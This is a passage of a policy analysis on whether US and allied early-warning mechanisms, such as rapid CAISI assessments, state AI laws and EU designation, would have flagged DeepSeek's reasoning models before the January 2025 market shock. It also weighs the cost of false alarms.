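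They blame the shortage on the intelligence agencies' preference for secrets. Officials in both countries commonly estimate that open sources supply 85% of useful intelligence on science and technology, yet American agencies treat them mainly as support for secret collection. A commission set up by Congress reached a similar conclusion in 2013. Congressional committees liked the idea of a centre but could not settle who would own it. Ownership matters because a centre inside an intelligence agency could easily become subordinate to the people who collect secrets, while one elsewhere might struggle to get senior officials to read its reports.

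The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, has proposed a related centre for techno-economic intelligence. The centre would study rivals' industries, investment and supply chains as well as their research, and could combine public and secret information. This wider view would help analysts assess a company like DeepSeek, whose chips, prices and technical papers interested different specialists.

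Both proposals mainly repair observation, the second of the four steps in early warning. DeepSeek's case suggests that observation was not the weakest step, since SemiAnalysis wrote about V2 within a day of its release, without a national centre. DeepSeek also publishes its main technical reports in English, so analysts who read Chinese would add most on matters such as a company's plans, its official backing and its founder's views. A permanent centre would be more useful if it also had a regular audience among officials, so that someone kept repeating the finding after the first article was forgotten.

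### Assessments within 72 hours

Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department, places the failure later in the chain. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes six recommendations, three of which bear directly on the speed of warning:

- The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. A classified version would reach other agencies, and allies where appropriate, within 96 hours.
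- It would also report on the whole Chinese AI industry twice a year, partly so that Congress could judge whether policy was working.
- The State Department would meet officials from nine allies every month to share information, agree on common tests and coordinate action against Chinese developers.

The 72-hour rule would cover at least seven companies: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It would apply only to new model families and significant upgrades, and the department would announce beforehand which developers and systems it planned to test. Remler wants Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work. If each of the seven companies had four major releases a year, CAISI would have to assess 28 models, with roughly $360,000 to $710,000 for each.

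Remler's evidence that this is feasible comes partly from personal experience. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler's August 2026 article in Just Security, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languished" inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. If so, testing took at most seven of the 253 days between R1's release and CAISI's published evaluation, which also covered later models. This is one former official's account, and it supports a policy Remler is promoting. However, it fits the general complaint in *Red Lines* that Commerce released its first three assessments weeks or months after the technical work was done.

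A deadline would therefore do more to get results delivered than to improve how they are judged, because the department could no longer hold them back. So Remler wants the commerce secretary to issue a formal directive making the 72-hour deadline binding, though the secretary could also withdraw it.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who know how to evaluate models often have little power and decisions often fall to people who cannot evaluate them. CAISI, for example, can measure a model's hacking ability but cannot order a power company to update its software.

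### What the House committees added

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword says that another House committee warned in 2012 about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Something similar happened with Chinese drones. The foreword says the response came "far too late" in each case, despite early warning.

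Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, describes several of the report's 12 recommendations. One is to evaluate Chinese models systematically, which would make CAISI's occasional assessments routine. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. The list would show who is using a model, though not what the model can do. Users are hard to identify now because companies can modify and rename open-weight models. If CAISI found a serious weakness in a model, officials could use the lists to contact the companies using it.

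The committees also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures are responses and would not provide early warning.

| Proposal | Step it mainly repairs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National open-source centre (Hannas and Chang) | Observation | Does not appear to exist |
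| Techno-economic intelligence centre | Observation and judgement | Does not appear to exist |
| 72-hour assessments (Remler) | Judgement and delivery | The fastest have taken about a week |
| Reports twice a year (Remler) | Delivery to Congress | A bill of November 2025 would require annual reports |
| Monthly allied meetings (Remler) | Delivery to allies | One joint assessment with Britain, in July 2026 |
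| Systematic evaluation (House report) | Judgement | Recommended on 20 November |
| AI bill of materials (House report) | Delivery to the right people | Recommended on 20 November |

Government agencies have begun to pay somewhat more attention to Chinese models. CAISI published three assessments of them before Remler's report came out in June and three more by mid-September. UK AISI, which Remler had criticised for ignoring Chinese models, joined CAISI in assessing Kimi K3. Remler had also recommended that CISA issue advisories on Chinese models. In September, CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that the House committees used in their investigation. It is unclear how much of this the proposals caused, since the models were also becoming harder to ignore.

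### Haste and false alarms

A 72-hour deadline leaves little time to catch testing errors. When Japan's AI safety institute first ran GLM-5.3 through a hacking benchmark, faulty settings made the model's score almost 14 times too low. A government that published such a score on the third day would have wrongly reassured hospitals about the model's hacking ability.

Remler answers that even a preliminary assessment is better than letting businesses adopt a model with no independent assessment. That is true when the assessment finds a danger, but a mistaken all-clear can be worse than no assessment. The proposal's standard set of tests is more useful, because preparing it in advance leaves testers fewer settings to get wrong. Testers can also limit a quick report to questions that a rough measurement can answer. In the joint assessment, K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for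 the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That gap was wide enough for a quick verdict, but a model that scored 70% would have needed longer testing before anyone gave one.

Speed would probably also produce more alarms, and by the earlier calculation most alarms from a quick screen would be false. Remler does not discuss this directly, but two features of the proposals would help. If CAISI assesses every major release on a schedule, most reports will describe ordinary models, and readers won't treat a report itself as an alarm. *Red Lines* also argues for measuring risk in absolute terms, by asking whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing instead of how far it trails American models. Officials would then get an alarm only when a model could do one of those things, however many models beat their predecessors.

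### Who wants the rival to look strong?

A government agency has a reason to make China look formidable when it asks Congress for money to watch China, and to make China look weak when it wants credit for its export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's boast in 2025 that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is an example of the second. The House foreword leans toward the first, saying that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. It relies partly on Anthropic's tests of exploit-writing. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills in general was less alarming, at six to seven months.

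Remler argues that rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks, and that testing what a model can do leaves less room for either. Such tests help, but officials still have to decide which abilities count as dangerous, and they can set the threshold high or low to suit themselves.

Just Security argues that joint assessments with allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the results as American protectionism. They would also make it harder for an American official to hide or exaggerate a result, because a foreign government would have the same data. But the allies in the proposed group are chosen partly for their "strategic alignment", so they may share Washington's assumptions. The group is also meant to coordinate action against Chinese developers, and Remler wants the United States to "go on offense" against them. Outsiders would trust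 the assessments more if the people who wrote them had no say in sanctions.

A single national centre has a similar weakness. It would simplify delivery, because officials would know whom to ask, but it would also give one group's assumptions more weight. A common remedy is to appoint an official devil's advocate, but Betts doubted that this works for long, because colleagues learn to listen to the advocate and then carry on as before. A second team in another agency, with its own tests, costs more but is harder to ignore.

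### A warning needs a plan

Officials acted late on Huawei even though the warning was correct, public and years early. The same may be true of DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies only in October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). That was 21 months after R1's release.

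Bans on use also do not stop attackers. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea is on Remler's list of nine allies, but a monthly meeting would have protected the banks only if it had led someone to fix their systems.

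Remler concedes that the threat calls for stronger measures than the recommendations, such as tighter export controls. The case for making them anyway is that officials cannot aim stronger measures well until they know what Chinese models can do. Just Security sets out a sequence in which test results lead to voluntary standards, which later support legal restrictions. This is sensible for deciding what American companies may host, but too slow for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability. Once such a model is released, defenders have to do most of the work, and they need to know in advance what to do when they receive a warning. CNAS (2025) treats situational awareness as one of three capacities a government needs, along with changing policy quickly and responding to incidents.

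A plan could also make uncertain alarms useful. As a rough rule, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

cost of the response < chance that the alarm is right × loss the response would prevent

An alarm with a 27% chance of being right justifies any precaution that costs less than about a quarter of the loss it would prevent. Asking hospitals to check their backups and bring forward urgent updates would probably qualify. Taking a payment system offline for a week probably would not, even if the alarm had a 78% chance of being right, unless the expected damage was very large. CISA could publish a list now of the steps each kind of alarm should trigger, with the cheap ones tied to a quick screen and the expensive ones to a full test. With a similar list, General Short would have known whether to guard his aircraft against saboteurs or get them into the air.

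## Which mechanisms would have given warning of DeepSeek in time?

A response plan is useful only if an alarm arrives to set it off. DeepSeek is a good case for checking which mechanisms would have raised one, because the dates and test scores are public. The check takes each mechanism as it stands in December 2026, applies it to the facts of 2024, and asks four questions:

1. Would it have covered DeepSeek?
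2. What event would have triggered it?
3. How long would it have taken?
4. Would American officials have had a usable warning before 27 January 2025, when technology shares fell?

A usable warning here means a credible statement that DeepSeek's reasoning models had come close to OpenAI's. It doesn't have to predict the fall in share prices, which almost nobody foresaw. The check also assumes that DeepSeek would have behaved the same way under the newer rules. This assumption makes the mechanisms look a little more effective than they would be, because a company that expects a government test may show less before launch.

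### Rules that would have missed DeepSeek

Pre-release testing in the United States would not have given warning of DeepSeek, because it is voluntary and DeepSeek had no reason to show the US government an unreleased model. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part, but none is required to. Congress may make Chinese laboratories ineligible for testing agreements. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have CAISI offer them only to an organisation "not located in a foreign adversary", a term that includes China.

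The state laws would have missed DeepSeek because its models used too little training compute. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. V3 used between 3.3 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24 operations, and the later training that turned it into R1 increased the chip-hours by about a twentieth.

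Being based in China would not necessarily have exempted DeepSeek. As Kwon and Casper note, New York's RAISE Act applies to any frontier model with even a partial presence in the state, and New Yorkers could use DeepSeek's chatbot. If the compute threshold had been 3 × 10^24 operations, both states' laws would have applied to V3. If DeepSeek had also had the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", it would have had to publish a risk summary by 26 December 2024, 32 days before the crash. But the summary covers catastrophic risk, so it would not have had to mention V3's low training cost or how close DeepSeek was to OpenAI.

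Incident reporting would not have given warning of DeepSeek. Kwon and Casper write that "Incident reporting captures failures but not the ongoing operations that precede them", and DeepSeek's rise involved no such failure. No model escaped, nobody was hurt, and DeepSeek released the weights itself. The nearest thing to an incident was the suspected extraction of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024, but the state definitions do not cover that, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped.

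The compute threshold would also have exempted DeepSeek from reporting on internal use, though such reports look more promising because DeepSeek had a stronger model than the public knew about. It had used an R1-series model to teach V3, as its V3 report disclosed in December. A quarterly summary filed on 31 December would have reached California 27 days before the crash. But even if it had been covered, DeepSeek could honestly have called the risks of its internal use negligible without mentioning that the model solved competition mathematics about as well as OpenAI's.

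### Could Brussels have designated the model?

V3's training compute was also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. Of the legal duties compared here, only those that follow designation could have applied to DeepSeek at the compute it used.

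An alert would have depended on someone noticing the model. DeepSeek published benchmark results with R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, and a member of the Commission's scientific panel who read them could have proposed an alert that week.

It is much less certain that a designation would have followed in time. R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview mainly in mathematics and trailed it in graduate-level science, so DeepSeek could have argued that the two were not equivalent. R1 fitted the description far better, but it came out only a week before the crash. The Act sets no deadline for designating a model, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation below the threshold, so there is no past case to use in estimating the delay. The panel's alert could also have stayed confidential.

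If DeepSeek had already been under the EU's duties and had signed the Code of Practice, outside evaluators might have seen R1 early. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days of access before a release, according to Kodama and Chen. R1 was released on 20 January, so following that recommendation would have given evaluators access by 23 December, 35 days before the crash. But signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

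### How quickly could testers have assessed the preview?

Evaluators can measure a foreign model once the public can use it, without the developer's consent and regardless of how much compute went into it. CAISI already does this work under the AI Action Plan, and the House Science Committee's text would require CAISI by law to evaluate systems from foreign adversaries.

In 2024 the government had testers but had not given them this task. On 20 November, the day R1-Lite-Preview appeared, the Commerce and State Departments were hosting the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a joint pre-deployment test with Britain from that winter, but no assessment of a foreign model until September 2025. (NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,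 or CAISSI.)

The preview came out on 20 November, 68 days before the crash. The table below counts from that date, using the speeds that testers have actually reached and the 72-hour deadline that the Commerce Department has not adopted.

| Speed of the assessment | Result available | Lead time before 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (proposed deadline) | 23 November 2024 | 65 days |
| 7 days (Kimi K3) | 27 November 2024 | 61 days |
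| 22 days (GLM-5.2, release to end of testing) | 12 December 2024 | 46 days |
| 31 days (GLM-5.2, release to publication) | 21 December 2024 | 37 days |
| 34 days (GLM-5.3, announcement to publication) | 24 December 2024 | 34 days |
| 253 days (R1) | 31 July 2025 | None: 185 days late |

At any speed it reached in 2026, CAISI would have warned officials in time. At its ordinary pace that summer, when it took 31 days to publish on GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026), officials would have had more than five weeks' warning. At the pace of the R1 evaluation, the warning would have come six months too late, although a former State Department official says that the testing itself took less than a week and the results then sat in the Commerce Department.

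Starting earlier can make up for a slow test. Even a 253-day assessment would have been ready on 14 January 2025, 13 days before the crash, if it had begun with V2's release in May 2024. But it would have measured a model weaker than GPT-4. V2 mattered because it had needed so little compute, and CAISI's capability tests do not measure compute use.

#### A model behind a chat window

People could chat with R1-Lite-Preview on DeepSeek's website but could not download its weights, which was an important limitation for testing. The 34 days for GLM-5.3 also include the two weeks between Zhipu's announcement and the release of the weights.

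If CAISI had insisted on having the weights of a DeepSeek reasoning model, it would have had to wait for R1 on 20 January. A 72-hour test would then have given officials four days' warning before the crash. A week-long test would have finished on the day of the crash, and one that took 20 days, as GLM-5.3's did once its weights were out, would have finished 13 days after it. The successful results in the table therefore depend on testers being willing to assess a model they can reach only through its developer's website.

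The nearest precedent is Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested before its weights were due, but they could run only some of their cyber tests on Moonshot's service. Testing R1-Lite-Preview would have been harder still. In a cyber range, software passes thousands of commands between the model and a simulated network, which is impractical through a chat page. DeepSeek could also have changed the model halfway through the test. Every question would have gone to DeepSeek's servers, so CAISI would have risked exposing any secret tasks it used.

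Mathematics was easier to check. One person could type the 30 problems of a year's AIME into a chat window in an afternoon. With 30 problems and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.09

So the test could not have confirmed that R1-Lite-Preview (52.5% by DeepSeek's figures) was better than o1-preview (44.6%). It could easily have shown that the two models performed at a similar level, and that R1-Lite-Preview was far above the 15.6% that R1-Zero later scored at the start of its training. New problems written that week would have dealt with the suspicion that the model had memorised the answers.

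It would have been a usable warning to say briefly that DeepSeek's preview roughly matched o1-preview at competition mathematics and that its other abilities were uncertain. Volunteers on LessWrong had reached much the same view within a day. A government test would have added little to what the volunteers knew, but officials would have found it harder to ignore.

#### What the report would have said

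The same findings could also have reassured officials. CAISI usually summarises a model by its average lag across several fields, and R1-Lite-Preview was much better at mathematics than at most other things. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own comparison implied a lag of two months, while CAISI estimated eight. A similar average in December 2024 could have led officials to believe that DeepSeek was comfortably behind, a few weeks before it matched the full o1. A report that led with the average would have hidden the warning in the mathematics score.

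No assessment of the preview could have covered price, because DeepSeek did not publish R1's prices until 20 January. A later test of running costs might have calmed investors, since a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it writes longer answers. In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance, but the comparison included American models that did not exist in January.

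The result would also have had to reach people outside CAISI. On 30 June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI published three more assessments of Chinese models in the next three months, so any such order either did not last or did not cover them. The House Science Committee's text would leave publication to the director's judgement but would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The second provision would probably have mattered more for DeepSeek, because the director could have reported a result without going through the Commerce Department's leadership.

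### Changing one fact at a time

DeepSeek was a foreign company that published a great deal and then released its models. Other surprises may not have all these features.

If DeepSeek had been a Californian startup that trained the same models on the same chips, the government could have seen the preview before the public did. With the full 30 days that the 2026 executive order allows, testing could have begun on 21 October 2024, 98 days before the crash. But the order sets no minimum period, and its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that stood out in mathematics might not have counted as a covered frontier model. The startup would also have had to volunteer. The five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026 were all large and well known, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that a laboratory can leave a voluntary system at any time. Under the House Science Committee's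 text, CAISI would have needed the startup's consent to publish any information the startup had supplied.

If DeepSeek had been based in California, the state laws would still have missed it, because its compute would have been about a thirtieth of the threshold. CAISI could have tested the preview once it was public, as it could with a Chinese model.

Now suppose that DeepSeek was Chinese but published nothing before launching R1 on 20 January. The 72-hour deadline would have given four days of lead time, and the fastest real assessments would have given none. Analysts would otherwise have had only indirect signs. The Cipher Brief suggests following local policy, and notes that Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, offers developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to help pay for computing power. That might have pointed an analyst to the city but not to the company.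 The estimate that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 Hopper chips, public since November 2024, would have been much more useful because, although a chip count is weak evidence of what a model can do, it does not depend on the developer publishing anything.

Finally, suppose DeepSeek had never released R1 and its parent company, High-Flyer, had used the model only to trade shares. Testers would have had nothing to download or chat with. The model would not have operated in New York or been on the European market, and it would have used too little compute for the state laws to apply. None of the public mechanisms would have revealed the model, though secret intelligence, a leak from an employee or an American company's logs might have.

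| Mechanism | DeepSeek as it was | American developer | Foreign developer, silent before launch | Foreign model, never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release testing | No | Yes, if the company volunteers | No | No |
| State reports at release | No | No | No | No |
| EU designation | Possible, but untried | Possible, but untried | Almost certainly too late | No |
| Incident reports | No | No | No | No |
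| Reports on internal use | No | No | No | No |
| Assessment of public models | Yes, 34 to 65 days | Yes, 34 to 65 days | Only with a 72-hour deadline, 4 days | No |

The reporting laws would have given poor warning of DeepSeek, partly because it used so little compute and had no accident. They would work better for an American company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and kept it for its own staff, as Anthropic first did with Mythos Preview. California would then receive a quarterly summary, and the law would protect some employees who reported a danger. A Chinese company in the same position would still not have to report anything in practice, because the states have no way to learn about the model or enforce a demand for information.

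### Would the same alarm have gone off too often?

Knowing what happened in January makes it easy to pick 20 November as the starting point. A fairer check is to write the rule down and apply it to other Chinese models from the same autumn. Under this rule, officials would hear about a foreign model whenever it matched a leading American model less than three months old in at least one field. The table uses the developers' own scores, except for Yi-Lightning, which visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared with other models in blind votes.

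| Release in 2024 | American model it roughly matched | Age of that model | Alarm? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Lightning (01.AI), 16 October | First version of GPT-4o, in users' votes | 5 months | No | 01.AI soon stopped training its largest models |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent), 5 November | Llama 3.1 405B, on general tests | 15 weeks | No | Little |
| R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek), 20 November | o1-preview, in mathematics | 10 weeks | Yes | R1, two months later |
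| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba), 28 November | o1-preview, in mathematics | 11 weeks | Yes | Little notice outside the field |

Alibaba reported that QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50% on the AIME, eight days after DeepSeek reported almost the same score. This alarm was correct about capability, although QwQ itself caused no shock. It also made the DeepSeek alarm more credible, because two Chinese companies had now reproduced OpenAI's method without using each other's weights. Alibaba released the weights at once, so CAISI could have tested the model properly. At the speed of the GLM-5.2 report, its assessment would have come out on 29 December, 29 days before the crash. It would have correctly warned about Chinese AI, but it would have named Alibaba instead of DeepSeek.

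The rule would have triggered another alarm for V3 on 26 December, because V3 scored close to a nine-week-old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's tests. That would have been the third alarm in 36 days, and each would have required a full test over the winter holidays. Third Way considers CAISI's current budget of $15 million too small for reliable and systematic assessments, so the testers would have had to choose which models to test.

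The result of this check depends heavily on the three-month limit, which suits DeepSeek suspiciously well. With a six-month limit, Yi-Lightning and Hunyuan-Large would also have set off alarms, and only two of the five alarms would have been about DeepSeek. The check covers only a few prominent releases, so it cannot show how often the rule would go wrong across the roughly 150 models that leading Chinese companies release in a year.

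A rule that compared Chinese models only with each other would be worse, because it would raise an alarm for every new leading Chinese model, however small the advance. It would have raised one in November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST found only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

The three-month rule would also have missed DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, the earliest sign that DeepSeek could do a lot with little compute. Officials could add a separate alarm for unusually cheap training, but Yi-Lightning would have triggered that one as well. Its developer said training cost about $3 million, roughly half the figure DeepSeek later gave for V3, and Nvidia's investors did not react.
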